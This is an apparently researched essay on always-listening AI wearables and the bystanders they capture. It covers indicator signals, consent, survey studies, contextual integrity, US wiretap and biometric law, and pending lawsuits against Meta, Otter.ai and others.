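A sign at the door gives the earliest warning. In Six Colors, Glenn Fleishman describes a gym with signs that forbid live streaming and ask members who film their exercises to keep other people out of shot. These rules are clear, but a visitor cannot tell from the signs whether anybody is breaking them. Sound recording also has no equivalent of keeping people out of shot. A member can point a camera at the wall, but a watch will still pick up the conversation at the next bench. Signs suit devices that the venue runs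 itself, such as a note-taking speaker in a meeting room, because the venue controls the microphone and can keep the sign accurate.

### When the signal never stops

A signal can mark when someone takes a photo, records a video or presses Live Rewind, because each is a short event. Siri Recap's all-day setting runs continuously. If Apple gave it a light that showed whenever it was active, the light would stay on all day.

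People learn little from a signal that hardly ever changes. In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of information. Seeing a light on therefore provides about 6.6 bits if it is on 1 per cent of the time, but only about 0.01 bits if it is on 99 per cent of the time. A friend who sees the rarely lit light knows that something has just started, while a light that is almost always on gives her no reason to treat this conversation differently.

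A constant light would show a newcomer that the device was on, but not which conversations would end up in the notes. People who saw the wearer every day would probably stop noticing the light. Portnoff and colleagues list this effect, known as habituation, among the risks of poorly designed warnings.

Apple could instead have the watch chime at the start of every conversation. If 20 people in an office wore such watches and each had 12 conversations in an eight-hour day, there would be 240 chimes, or one every two minutes, and people often couldn't tell whose watch had chimed. One design in Bukhari and colleagues' study, which alerts every phone near a recording device, would have the same problem on a full train.

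It may be easier to make the listening intermittent. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a prototype microphone with a visible indicator that uses vibrations in the wearer's body to limit recording between the wearer's utterances. An indicator that follows the microphone would go on and off during a conversation, so people nearby could again learn something from it. However, the microphone still picks up bystanders who talk over the wearer, and it would be little use to someone who wants notes on what other people said. *The Pen* (2026), about an assistant worn on the ear and used in short episodes, also warns that people find it harder to tell what a device is doing when it listens continuously.

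Meta has considered leaving the light off. In July, the same week as the tampering announcement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the company was reportedly testing a more intrusive prototype. MacRumors, relaying the Financial Times, described glasses that collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Meta's executives did not want the LED on while these "super sensing" features ran. A software update could bring the features to existing glasses. Under one proposal, Meta would extract information from the sound and images without storing the originals, which supporters consider less of a threat to privacy. The plans may still change, but if Meta goes ahead without a light, people who have learned from its billboards to look for one will see a dark LED and assume the glasses aren't recording them.

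## Whether bystanders can consent

Lights and chimes can at best tell people that a device is capturing something. One owner of camera glasses whom Wang and colleagues interviewed saw little point in that: "I know, but can I stop it?" For bystanders' consent to count, they must be able to stop the capture. Ethicists generally accept consent only if the person understands what she is agreeing to (informed), could refuse without suffering for it (voluntary), agrees to a particular use (specific) and can change her mind later (revocable).

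Using the watch to take notes for an announced hour in a meeting can meet all four conditions, provided the wearer explains who will see the notes and switches the watch off if anyone objects. Each condition is hard to meet when the watch captures conversations all day.

### Testing all-day capture

The barista in Cox's café couldn't consent because he didn't know that the watch was taking notes. Telling him would not have been enough, because people often don't know what software can do with what a device picks up. For *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 102 people about headsets that overlay digital images on the wearer's view. They recruited mainly through channels for people interested in such headsets, yet more than half didn't know that the devices might estimate a bystander's emotions or pulse.

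Bystanders also have to feel able to refuse. Wang and colleagues asked bystanders how they would react to someone recording with glasses in six situations. In most of them, only 10 to 15 per cent would passively accept it, but in a work meeting 35 per cent would, perhaps because employees find it hard to object. Objecting can be awkward among strangers too. *VueBuds* warns that people may silently put up with recording if the gesture for refusing it seems hostile, so a wearer can't treat silence as consent.

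Someone who agrees in the morning to a day of note-taking doesn't know what she will be talking about that afternoon, whereas someone who agrees to a photograph knows roughly what it will show. Paneva (2026) points out that with continuous sensing, decisions about privacy no longer come at discrete moments. The purpose of the recording can also change, as when an assistant turns a joke about Lisbon into a calendar invite.

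Withdrawing consent is hardest. The barista could have asked Cox to delete the summary, but he would have had to learn of it first and then take Cox's word that no copy remained. Removing only the barista's remarks would have been awkward because Apple's summaries don't label speakers, so Cox would have had to pick them out from memory. Assistants that keep information about people for months make withdrawal even harder. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes one that listens to conversations and builds a lasting profile of the wearer, including names and relationships. The other people in the conversation can't see or query the profile, and the paper leaves the problem of their consent to be solved before anyone deploys the system.

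### Whom a wearer could ask

Wearers can most easily ask the person they are talking to for consent. The request takes one sentence, and the person can refuse or wait until another day to share something. Fortuna recalls that people who wanted notes of a conversation used to ask first. Plaud, which makes AI note-taking devices, still tells its customers to get whatever consent the law requires. That leaves wearers responsible for asking, and those in the diary study *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024) already felt burdened by having to protect the people around them.

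Partners and colleagues could give standing permission, but they can't foresee everything it will cover. Cox's partner might have agreed to notes on dinner plans without imagining that they would extend to a therapy session. People also can't easily leave a home or a job to escape a microphone. Even device owners have misgivings about recordings. The 116 smart speaker owners surveyed by Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) disliked the idea of companies keeping recordings permanently, especially those of children and guests. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable that alerts people when they use words they are trying to avoid. One participant felt uncomfortable wearing it around friends and family, even though it stores no audio.

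Asking strangers for consent is difficult because there are so many of them. If a wearer comes within earshot of 40 people a day and spends 15 seconds asking each of them, the total is only 10 minutes, but 15 seconds is too short to explain what the watch keeps. Most of the 40 would also be busy. If the wearer needs everyone's agreement, a single refusal stops the notes. In a group of ten who would each agree with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, all ten would agree only about 35 per cent of the time.

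Ownership of always-listening devices doesn't have to be very high before a bystander who wants to stay out of other people's notes has to ask about them daily. If 5 per cent of people wear one and she meets 20 people in a day, the chance that at least one of them is a wearer is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. At 1 per cent, it would be about 18 per cent. Both figures assume that every device is listening and that wearers are spread evenly, though they probably cluster in certain offices and cities.

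People who are talked about but not present cannot be asked for consent. A customer in Cox's café mentioned the city where their girlfriend's family lives, and it ended up in a stranger's notes. The girlfriend may never have been to the café. No chime could have alerted her, and nobody there had the authority to consent for her. Friends have always gossiped about absent friends, but this didn't usually leave a stranger with a written record.

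Young children can't give valid consent, and a parent who consents for her own child can't consent for a visiting classmate. According to Fortuna, Amazon's Bee makes the wearer responsible for data about minors. Recording is especially risky for some children. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) describes café interviews in which a foster parent feared that somebody might identify her foster children from footage, and a woman who worked in social services feared the same for victims of domestic violence.

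Patients may be too ill or too dependent on the staff to object, and they can't walk out of a ward. Of Wang and colleagues' six situations, the hospital worried bystanders the most after the gym, scoring 5.26 on a seven-point scale of concern. Yet patients also have some of the best reasons to wear these devices. A patient who has just received a frightening diagnosis may remember little of what the doctor said next, and a summary could help, although the device might also pick up the patient behind the curtain. *Privacy Equilibrium* (Rajaram, Chen and Nebeling, 2025) gives the example of a visually impaired person who finds the way through a hospital with glasses that describe the surroundings. Asking that person to switch them off would protect other patients but reduce the wearer's independence.

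### What bystanders say they want

Denning and colleagues went to eight Seattle cafés in 2013. One researcher sat working in glasses with a dummy camera while another interviewed 31 customers. The researchers favoured people who had probably noticed the glasses, but 11 of those interviewed hadn't. Sixteen were indifferent to being around such a device, 12 reacted negatively and one positively. Seventeen said they would want the wearer to ask permission before recording, and seven said they wouldn't or didn't care; the remaining answers were missing or unclear. Only 12 people had reacted negatively, so at least five of the 17 who wanted to be asked had not. Those people seem to have seen permission as a matter of courtesy or respect more than fear. Even so, several interviewees thought asking everyone would be impractical. The sample is small, and the researchers treat the counts as rough.

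O'Hagan and colleagues found that respondents' willingness to be included depended on who was wearing the headset and what its software was doing. More than 80 per cent wanted a stranger's headset to leave them out by default if it captured them in 3D or read their emotions or bodily signals. When a friend's headset only altered how they looked to the friend, nearly 70 per cent were content to be included by default. The camera data could be much the same in both cases, so asking bystanders only whether they consent to "recording" would miss most of what they care about. Respondents were mostly under 35 and knew more about the technology than the general public.

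Those two studies were mainly about cameras. The closest study of speech is *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 178 Americans. Each participant listened to about two minutes of a real conversation, recorded in a home for linguistic research, and was asked to imagine being one of the speakers while an always-listening assistant was on. Participants then suggested services the assistant could offer, such as recommending a restaurant or booking a doctor's appointment, and decided whether it could use the conversation for them. They refused for 47 per cent of the services, allowed part of the conversation for 25 per cent and allowed all of it for 28 per cent. Thirty per cent of participants refused every service, including the ones they had just thought up, while 39 per cent refused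 none.

How useful a service seemed and how comfortable participants felt with it predicted their choices better than how sensitive the conversation was. But participants imagined getting something in return, and the barista got nothing from Cox's notes. People in his position would probably refuse more often, though the survey didn't test this.

More recent work has compared the views of bystanders and wearers. Wang and colleagues found that bystanders wanted wearers to seek prior consent more than wearers were willing to. The gap was widest among strangers at a gym, at 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. *See Me If You Can* (2026), an interview study with 18 people, proposed glasses that protect everyone by default and reveal only those who agree. Bystanders called such protection essential, but wearers complained that it limited what they could see in their pictures. Windl, Laboda and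 Mayer (2025) drew on two focus groups and 11 experts to produce a flowchart for choosing how to ask for consent in different situations, which suggests that a single button is unlikely to be enough.

### Whether people speak differently

In Wang and colleagues' survey, between 65 and 90 per cent of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something about a recording. Most would avoid the camera. Between 26 and 51 per cent would ask the wearer to stop, and at most 13 per cent would complain to somebody in charge. These are intentions, and people often act less boldly than they say they will. Bystanders also have fewer options with a microphone, because turning away doesn't help. The nearest equivalent is to say less or change the subject.

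Little is known about whether they would do that. Fortuna writes that even the possibility of recording changes behaviour, but he names no study. Neuroscience News' *Smart Glasses, Dumb Etiquette?* describes an experiment in which five pairs discussed how to survive in a desert while one person in each pair wore camera glasses. The wearers felt less anxious, and their partners worried about being recorded. ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) reports a commercial survey in which 72 per cent of more than 1,000 Americans had a similar worry about camera wearables in public. Neither the experiment nor the survey measured what people said or left unsaid. A better test would be to tell a random half of the pairs that a watch was taking notes and compare the topics the two halves raised.

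If the effect is real, it comes from expecting to be recorded. People won't hold back around a secret device until they learn that such devices are common, and then they may hold back even when no device is present. Cox writes that some people already assume they are being recorded all the time. When a device is announced, a friend may not confide something she otherwise might have, but she can choose what to withhold, and she can speak freely once the device is off.

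### Contextual integrity and the barista's remark

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, has a theory called contextual integrity that explains why the notes seem wrong even though the barista was talking in a public place about nothing especially private. Under this theory, information should flow by the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret.

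Judging a flow of information means identifying the setting, the people involved (who shares the information, who receives it and whom it is about), the kind of information, and the terms on which it may be shared, which Nissenbaum calls transmission principles. For example, if a patient tells her doctor about a rash on the understanding that the doctor may consult a specialist but won't tell her employer, telling the employer would violate those terms.

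In the café, the barista was making small talk about himself with a customer. Normally, the customer could remember the trick for getting a cheap game and perhaps repeat it to a friend, but would probably forget most of it by the weekend. Siri Recap changed those terms, though not the speaker or the subject. It turned the remark into a written note, stored with the time and place, which Cox could search, keep for good or export. For the customers Cox overheard, the recipient changed too, because they had been talking to the barista, not to Cox.

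O'Hagan and colleagues point out that wearables don't fit the theory well, because people wear a headset in every kind of setting, few norms for it exist yet, and mass adoption could disrupt the old ones. If most customers wore note-taking watches, people might come to expect a note of their small talk, and the barista would seem to lose the grounds for objecting. Under the theory, though, a new norm must also be judged by whose interests it serves and how it affects values such as fairness and liberty. Makers of watches and baristas may judge it differently, so the theory is better at identifying what is in dispute than at settling it.

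### Letting software ask instead

Since a wearer can't ask everyone in a café for consent, engineers have proposed ways for devices to work out who agrees. In one, people who consent enrol by giving the device a sample of their speech, and it discards everyone else's. *WSCoach* suggests something like this for the wearer's voice, along with microphones that can tell which direction a sound comes from, but doesn't demonstrate it. The device would still have to analyse a stranger's voice briefly to tell that it isn't enrolled, and it would work less well when people talk over each other. It would also keep what other people said if an enrolled person repeated it, as in "So you're leaving him?"

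An assistant could instead wait for spoken consent, such as somebody saying "Sure" when the wearer asks "Do you mind if I take notes?" But it must already be listening to hear the answer. The software would also have to tell a sincere yes from a sarcastic one, and it would have no way of knowing that the person who said "fine" works for the wearer and may not feel free to refuse. Each person can consent only for themselves, so the assistant would have to notice when somebody else joins the conversation.

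Opt-out systems, by contrast, let devices record everyone who doesn't object. Wang and colleagues had ten camera-glasses users and ten researchers or designers rate twelve technologies, including refusal gestures, markers on clothing and phones that broadcast their owners' wishes. One participant likened markers to victim-blaming, because the person at risk has to do the work. No user chose gestures for public places. Users rated a system that sends a request to every bystander's phone 5.8 out of 7 for protection but 2.6 for convenience. One user imagined negotiating with 100 people at a tourist site before taking a picture. Phone-based systems also leave out anyone without a phone, including most small children. None of these signals works unless the maker of the recording device chooses to support it.

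Recognising people who have refused also requires storing data that identifies them. To skip the barista's voice on every visit, a device has to keep his voiceprint, even though he wanted to be left alone. The same is true of faces. Denning and colleagues warn that a face-recognition register of people who object could leak as much private information as it protects, and one of Wang and colleagues' participants called such a database "extremely dangerous". Lists of people who have agreed are safer in this respect, because they hold voiceprints or face data only from those people.

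Blurring works on faces, and doing it by default spares bystanders the effort of objecting. But one owner said that her glasses could already record only four ten-minute videos before the battery died, and blurring would drain it sooner. There is no good equivalent for speech, because software that disguises a voice leaves the words intact, and the words of the therapy session were what upset Cox's partner.

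Location rules, which switch recording off in certain places, scored highest for protection in the same study, with 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and 6.0 from users. They suit changing rooms and toilets, where recording should be off whoever is present. However, satellite positioning can't distinguish one floor from another, and a place's use can change by the hour. Denning and colleagues mention an auditorium that might host a children's play one day and an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting the next.

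A venue can ban these devices without any software, but its staff have to spot them. They might spot glasses, but a watch running Siri Recap looks the same as one with the feature off, so a pub would have to ban all such watches or inspect its customers' settings. A strict ban would also turn away visually impaired visitors who use the devices, unless the venue made exceptions.

### A right, a memory or a limit on use

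Some people regard consent as a right. They think a person should decide who keeps her words, because the words are hers, even if the record never harms her. The café customers who didn't mind the glasses but wanted to be asked seem to have thought something like this. On this view, a wearer who can't ask everyone on the train should switch the watch off there. That would end all-day capture in most public places, including for people who depend on it to make up for a failing memory.

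The usual reply is that people have always remembered and written down what others say, and that nobody thinks a diarist needs permission. One man in Denning and colleagues' study said he was consciously sharing just by being present. The researchers add that a wearer may have a moral or legal right to record for memories, self-protection or journalism. An employee whose manager bullies her in private may have no way to show what happened except by recording it.

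This reply fails for conversations the wearer never noticed, like those of the other customers in the café. Even when the wearer was listening, memory fades, and few people make the effort to write things down all day. A machine's summary may also be harder to dispute than a person's recollection, because it can look impartial even when it is wrong. How much these differences matter depends on the design. A short summary that disappears after a week is fairly close to what an attentive friend would remember, but a searchable transcript of every conversation since last spring contains much more.

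A third position is that limits on use protect people better than consent does. Rules could require devices to quickly delete what they hear, forbid them to identify strangers, or stop an assistant from acting on a bystander's words. Such rules would cover the customer in earshot and the absent girlfriend, whom no one can ask. They also fit O'Hagan and colleagues' finding that people judge a device more by what it does with the data than by its sensors. But a bystander can't see whether anyone obeys the rules. Malkin, Egelman and Wagner (2019), in *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, concluded that the technical methods of the time couldn't enforce such restrictions. Apple's isolated hardware now partly enforces such limits by deleting the audio, but it can't stop a wearer who reads a summary from telling the neighbours.

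Limits on use can't replace asking for consent when asking is easy. Cox could have asked, since Cox's partner was in the next room, and deleting the summary of the therapy session after a week would not have changed the fact that Cox had read it. For strangers and absent people, only limits could work, but wearers may not adopt them willingly. In the gym scenario, bystanders and wearers differed by 1.04 points on controls on sharing the recording, a larger gap than on asking for consent beforehand.

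## Recording law in the United States

Wearers who won't limit their own note-taking may still be legally liable for it. US federal and state laws restrict listening in on conversations. Legislators wrote most of these laws with telephone taps and hidden tape recorders in mind, but judges now have to apply them to devices that turn speech into notes and may never store the audio.

### The federal Wiretap Act

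The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intentionally intercept somebody else's communication. The act covers telephone calls and, since an amendment in 1986, digital messages. It also covers speech in a room, but only if the speech is an "oral communication", which means that the speaker shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting the words and the circumstances justify that expectation. This would include a couple talking quietly in their own kitchen, but not a man shouting across a car park.

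Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device. The contents include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of what somebody said. A hearing aid doesn't count as a device unless it makes the user's hearing better than normal. People who illegally intercept communications face up to five years in prison. Victims can also sue, and a court may award them $10,000 even if they lost no money.

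People who record their own conversations usually escape these penalties because section 2511(2)(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires only one-party consent. A private person may intercept a conversation if she takes part in it or if one participant has agreed beforehand. But the exception doesn't protect anyone whose purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue), as Simpson describes in *Dressing old laws in class-action suits*.

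A man may therefore secretly record his colleague to remember her instructions, but not to blackmail her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Sussman v. ABC* (1999) that this limit depends on the purpose of the recording. If the purpose is lawful, the exception applies even when the method invades somebody's privacy, and the victim has to rely on other laws.

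### States that require everyone's consent

Federal law doesn't displace stricter state law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) lists nine states with all-party consent: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Most others, including New York and Texas, accept the consent of one participant. Someone who wears a recording watch on the train from New York to Boston therefore becomes subject to the all-party rule, even though the watch's settings haven't changed.

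Section 632 of the California Penal Code forbids using an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication, including one made in person, without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that a party wants to keep it among the participants. *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the section's exclusion for people who may reasonably expect somebody to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation can be confidential even if the speaker wouldn't mind the listener repeating it later.

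Section 631 forbids reading messages in transit over a wire, line or cable without everyone's consent. Under section 637.2, victims of either offence can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is more. They don't have to prove any damage. In theory, a wearer who secretly recorded one confidential conversation with a different person on each of 20 working days would owe those people a total of $100,000.

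The Massachusetts statute, section 99 of chapter 272 of the General Laws, instead forbids people to "secretly hear" or "secretly record" speech with a device unless all parties have authorised it, whether or not the speech is confidential. In *Commonwealth v. Hyde* (2001), the state's highest court upheld the conviction of a driver who had recorded a traffic stop with a hidden tape recorder. The court noted that he could have held the recorder in plain sight. A federal appeals court has since ruled that the state can't apply the ban to recordings of police officers on duty in public, but the ban still covers recordings of other people.

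### Two conversations in a café

Suppose a watch running Siri Recap captures its wearer's conversation with a barista, then one between two strangers at the next table. Suppose also that a court would treat this capture as interception or recording, which is uncertain.

Because the wearer took part in the chat with the barista, federal law didn't require her to get anyone else's consent to capture it, even though the barista didn't know about the watch. She would be liable only if she captured the chat to commit a crime or a tort.

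One-party consent cannot cover the strangers' conversation, because the wearer is not a party to it and neither stranger has agreed. The result then depends on whether their conversation is an oral communication. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), another federal appeals court listed some relevant factors: how loudly people spoke, how close others were, whether the speakers tried to keep the conversation private, whether a listener needed technology to hear it, and where it took place. The police had hidden a microphone at a grave, and the relatives it recorded lost because they hadn't shown that they could reasonably expect privacy there.

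Two people talking quietly in a corner of the café would have a fair claim that they expected privacy. Their claim would be stronger if the watch picked up words that its wearer couldn't hear. Customers joking with the barista across a busy counter would have a weak claim.

In California, the wearer also needs the barista's consent, but only if their conversation was confidential. With a queue behind the wearer, the barista can reasonably expect to be overheard, so California's all-party rule would not protect him. It would not protect the strangers either, unless they kept their voices down. Massachusetts law covers speech whether or not it is confidential, so the wearer would probably break the law there by secretly recording either conversation.

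| Law | The wearer's chat with the barista | The strangers' conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Lawful, unless the purpose is a crime or a tort | Illegal if the strangers could justifiably expect no interception |
| California | Illegal without the barista's consent if the chat is confidential | Illegal without both strangers' consent if the conversation is confidential |
| Massachusetts | Illegal if the capture is secret | Illegal if the capture is secret |

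People recorded at home have the strongest claims. Someone talking to a therapist behind a closed door plainly expects privacy. If a partner's watch records the session from the next room, one-party consent would not protect the wearer in any state, because the wearer is not part of the conversation.

Always-listening devices could weaken the protection in federal and Californian law by becoming common. If millions of people wear them, a judge may find that nobody in a café can reasonably expect to go unrecorded. In an objection quoted in the California committee's analysis, law professor Daniel Solove argues that people in public rely on obscurity, because others usually aren't watching or listening, and that the law is wrong to treat whatever isn't secret as unprotected. The Massachusetts wording applies to secret recording regardless of what the speaker expects, so the spread of the devices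 should make less difference there.

A warning can also help the wearer, because someone who hears that a watch is taking notes and keeps talking has arguably consented, and the capture is no longer secret. Federal law requires prior consent, so the warning has to come before the capture, and Live Rewind's late chime would not be enough. Bloomberg Government advises companies to announce an AI notetaker, get everyone's agreement and have a procedure for people who join late.

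### What an all-day wearer intends

The federal and Californian offences both require intent. A wearer who switches on all-day note-taking intends to capture conversations, but she may not intend to capture the one at the next table. California's supreme court dealt with a similar problem in *People v. Superior Court* (1969), holding that a person has the necessary intent if she wants to record a confidential conversation or knows "to a substantial certainty" that her equipment will do so.

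On her first day with the watch, the wearer could honestly say she was surprised that it recorded other people, but that would be much harder to claim after a week of reading summaries of their lunch conversations. The same reasoning could apply to a company that knows how often its devices activate by mistake.

An employee with a bullying manager can lawfully record their conversations in secret in New York or Texas because she takes part in them. In California, she would need his consent unless an exemption applied. An AI summary may not help her much as evidence. Bloomberg Government describes a 2024 case in which a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained errors.

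### Summarising speech without keeping the sound

The Wiretap Act requires only that somebody acquire the contents of a communication, so Apple's claim that no recording exists would not settle whether the Act applies. A spy listening live through a hidden microphone intercepts a conversation without recording it. A Siri Recap summary fits the Act's phrase "substance, purport, or meaning" rather well. Federal courts also require the acquisition to happen during the communication, but the watch takes in the words as people speak them, so deleting the audio later shouldn't matter.

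Apple and its customers' best argument is that software can process speech without anyone acquiring it. If the watch picks up a stranger's speech and overwrites the sound without using it, nobody has learned what she said. The same is true of a rolling buffer that nobody opens. The argument is much weaker once the wearer can read a summary.

California's law covers eavesdropping as well as recording, so Weinstein thought Apple's feature might be illegal there even if the watch records nothing. But Section 632 applies only to an "amplifying or recording" device, and Apple could argue that a watch that holds sound briefly and passes it on is neither. A court could still find that temporarily holding 15 seconds of sound counts as recording it.

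An older case, *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), complicates Apple's comparison of a summary with notes written after a conversation. A woman had asked a lawyer to listen on an extension while she talked to her husband on the telephone. California's supreme court accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks having the secret repeated, but it distinguished this from live access by an unannounced second listener, who it said could be "a person or mechanical device". A watch that processes words as they are spoken resembles that second listener more than it resembles someone who later repeats the conversation in handwritten notes.

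A hard-of-hearing wearer who uses Live Rewind could argue that the watch is like a hearing aid, which federal law exempts. That argument seems reasonable when she rereads what a friend across the table said, but it would not cover reading a conversation that people with normal hearing could not have followed.

### The wearer or the maker

If a recording is illegal, the person who switched the device on is the obvious one to blame, and technology companies prefer that answer. A coalition led by TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, told the California committee that the wearer is responsible because a manufacturer can't control where people use its products.

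This argument is more convincing for a plain camera, where the wearer chooses when to film, than for an ambient assistant like Siri Recap, whose software selects which conversations enter the notes. The wearer also has less money than the maker, and the barista is unlikely to discover what the wearer did, let alone hire a lawyer over it. Class actions against companies are more practical because a lawyer can combine thousands of small claims into one suit.

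Federal law also forbids making or selling a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. A bug disguised as a pen might qualify. The ban is unlikely to cover smartwatches and camera glasses because they have many other uses.

Most of the litigation has instead asked whether a company that processes speech for a customer is the customer's tool or a third party. Nobody can eavesdrop on her own conversation, so if the company is merely her tool, it shares her protection as a participant. If it is a third party, it needs consent of its own. Courts in California have used two tests:

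- Under the extension test, a vendor is a third party only if it actually uses the captured data for its own purposes. Otherwise it resembles a tape recorder in the customer's hand.
- Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the data for its own purposes, even if it never does.

The capability test gained support through *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. Florentino Javier asked for a quote on an insurance website, which allegedly used another company's software to record what he typed and clicked. He then pressed a button to agree to a privacy policy. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that consent given after the recording was not valid under section 631. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that Javier had sued too late, but also concluded that the software company could plausibly be a third party because it was capable of using the data for other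 purposes.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerned software closer to an ambient assistant. Callers to companies such as Verizon and Home Depot alleged that Google's software had transcribed and analysed their calls without their knowledge, and suggested replies to the staff. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to Simpson, the judge applied the capability test to the parts of section 631 that don't mention using the information, and noted that Google's terms of service allowed for such use. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. Google has since argued that the callers consented and that what they said wasn't private.

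Later that year, another judge in the same district applied the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about an AI assistant that allegedly took a customer's telephone order for Domino's Pizza. But companies have won elsewhere. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an Illinois federal court accepted in January 2026 that a telephone company's AI analysis of calls to a dentist fell within a federal exemption for the ordinary course of business. That exemption is for communications providers, so a pendant maker might not qualify.

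These cases involve telephone lines and websites, which section 631 covers. A conversation in a café doesn't travel over a wire, so a bystander there would have to rely on section 632, and a court might not apply the tests in the same way. If it did, companies would benefit under the capability test from designing systems whose data they cannot access. Apple could point to servers that store nothing and invite outside experts to confirm it. A startup that reserves the right to improve its products with customers' recordings would have a weak defence even if it had never used that right.

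Under either test, the participant's protection does not cover recording strangers at the next table, because the wearer is not part of their conversation and the tool's protection depends on hers.

### Otter.ai and the purpose of a recording

*Brewer v. Otter.ai* concerns a notetaker that joins online meetings at a customer's request and transcribes them, much as pendants do with conversations in a room. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, alleges that it transcribed without his consent a Zoom meeting he attended. He also alleges that Otter by default asks only the host for permission, leaves customers to get everyone else's, and uses the conversations to train its speech recognition.

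The California claims are fairly conventional, since that state requires everyone's consent. The federal claim is harder because federal law requires only one party's consent, and Otter's customer agreed. Brewer therefore relies on the exception for recordings made to commit a crime or tort. He argues that Otter captured his words to train its AI, and that this was both an intrusion on his private affairs and a theft of his property (conversion).

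If courts accept this argument, one participant's consent would no longer protect a company that trains AI on what the others said. But conversion normally means depriving someone of property, and Brewer still has his words. Under *Sussman*, a company could also argue that its purpose, improving a product, was lawful regardless of its method. The intrusion claim looks stronger, particularly if people in the meeting had no way to know about the training.

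The court combined Brewer's case with similar ones as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. By early 2026, it had not ruled on the merits, and the law firm MoFo described the litigation as in its early stages. Bloomberg Government expected that the wiretapping question could take years to resolve if the losing side appealed.

In a similar dispute, Jose Saucedo sued the hospital operator Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025, alleging that an ambient AI tool had secretly recorded patients' conversations with their doctors. He also alleges that the resulting notes contained standard language stating that patients had consented, when nobody had asked them. Patients would probably have little trouble showing that a conversation in a doctor's consulting room was confidential under section 632, which is the barista's main difficulty.

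### Lawsuits over Meta's glasses

In October 2026, an owner of Meta's glasses sued the company in a California federal court. According to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, he alleges that the glasses recorded several of his conversations even though he had not said the trigger words. He wants to represent other owners. Apple settled comparable claims about Siri without admitting wrongdoing.

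If the allegation is true, Meta cannot argue that the wearer chose to record. It also lacks the usual source of one-party consent, because an owner who gave no command arguably did not agree to the recording. Meta could reply that a misactivation is an accident and that the Wiretap Act punishes only intentional interception. The outcome may then depend largely on what the company knew. An engineer who sets a detection threshold knows that the device will sometimes activate by mistake, though not when or in whose home.

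In another case against Meta, the plaintiffs amended their complaint on 31 August to add bystanders who never owned the glasses, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). They allege that Meta stored private videos from the glasses and used them to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg wrote in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* that the new claims raise doubts about whether privacy laws adequately protect non-users.

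Lawyers are also trying to hold makers responsible for the design itself. A 230-page complaint against Meta combines wiretapping claims with product-defect theories (Sellers, 2026, *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*). Product-defect law could suit bystanders better because a court would examine whether the glasses were unreasonably dangerous to other people, without having to decide who intercepted what. But courts developed that law mainly for physical injuries, so a bystander whose only injury is embarrassment may struggle to use it.

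### Voiceprints and faceprints in Illinois

In Illinois, a company can be liable even if it doesn't capture what people say. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints and face scans. Before collecting them, a company or individual must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release, which can be signed electronically. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that they can sue even if the violation caused them no other harm.

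Software creates a voiceprint when it measures a voice closely enough to recognise the speaker again. An ordinary sound recording is not a voiceprint, so the risk comes mainly from speaker attribution. Apple left that out of Siri Recap, which should keep the watch largely outside the Illinois statute. A device that learns to label a wearer's friends by name would need a signature from each of them. It is less clear whether signatures are needed if the device labels people only "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and deletes its measurements of their voices afterwards.

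The statute also complicates the proposal to discard the speech of anyone who hasn't enrolled. The device would have to compare the barista's voice with the enrolled ones, and he hasn't signed anything. The designers could argue that a comparison lasting a fraction of a second doesn't collect anything, but a court might interpret "collect" more broadly.

Face recognition in glasses would be subject to the same requirement for every passer-by. A wearer walking through Chicago could not collect written releases from the people she passed. Consumer Reports told the California committee that Meta reportedly planned to bring face recognition back to its glasses.

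### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote SB 1130 because she thought California's recording laws assumed visible devices. According to CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), the final version would have required every wearable recording device sold in the state from 2028 to have a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the indicator, or to record somebody without explicit consent in any part of a business where that person reasonably expects privacy. Offenders would have faced up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine, and companies up to $2,500 for each knowing violation. The bill exempted hearing aids and devices that people with disabilities need in daily life.

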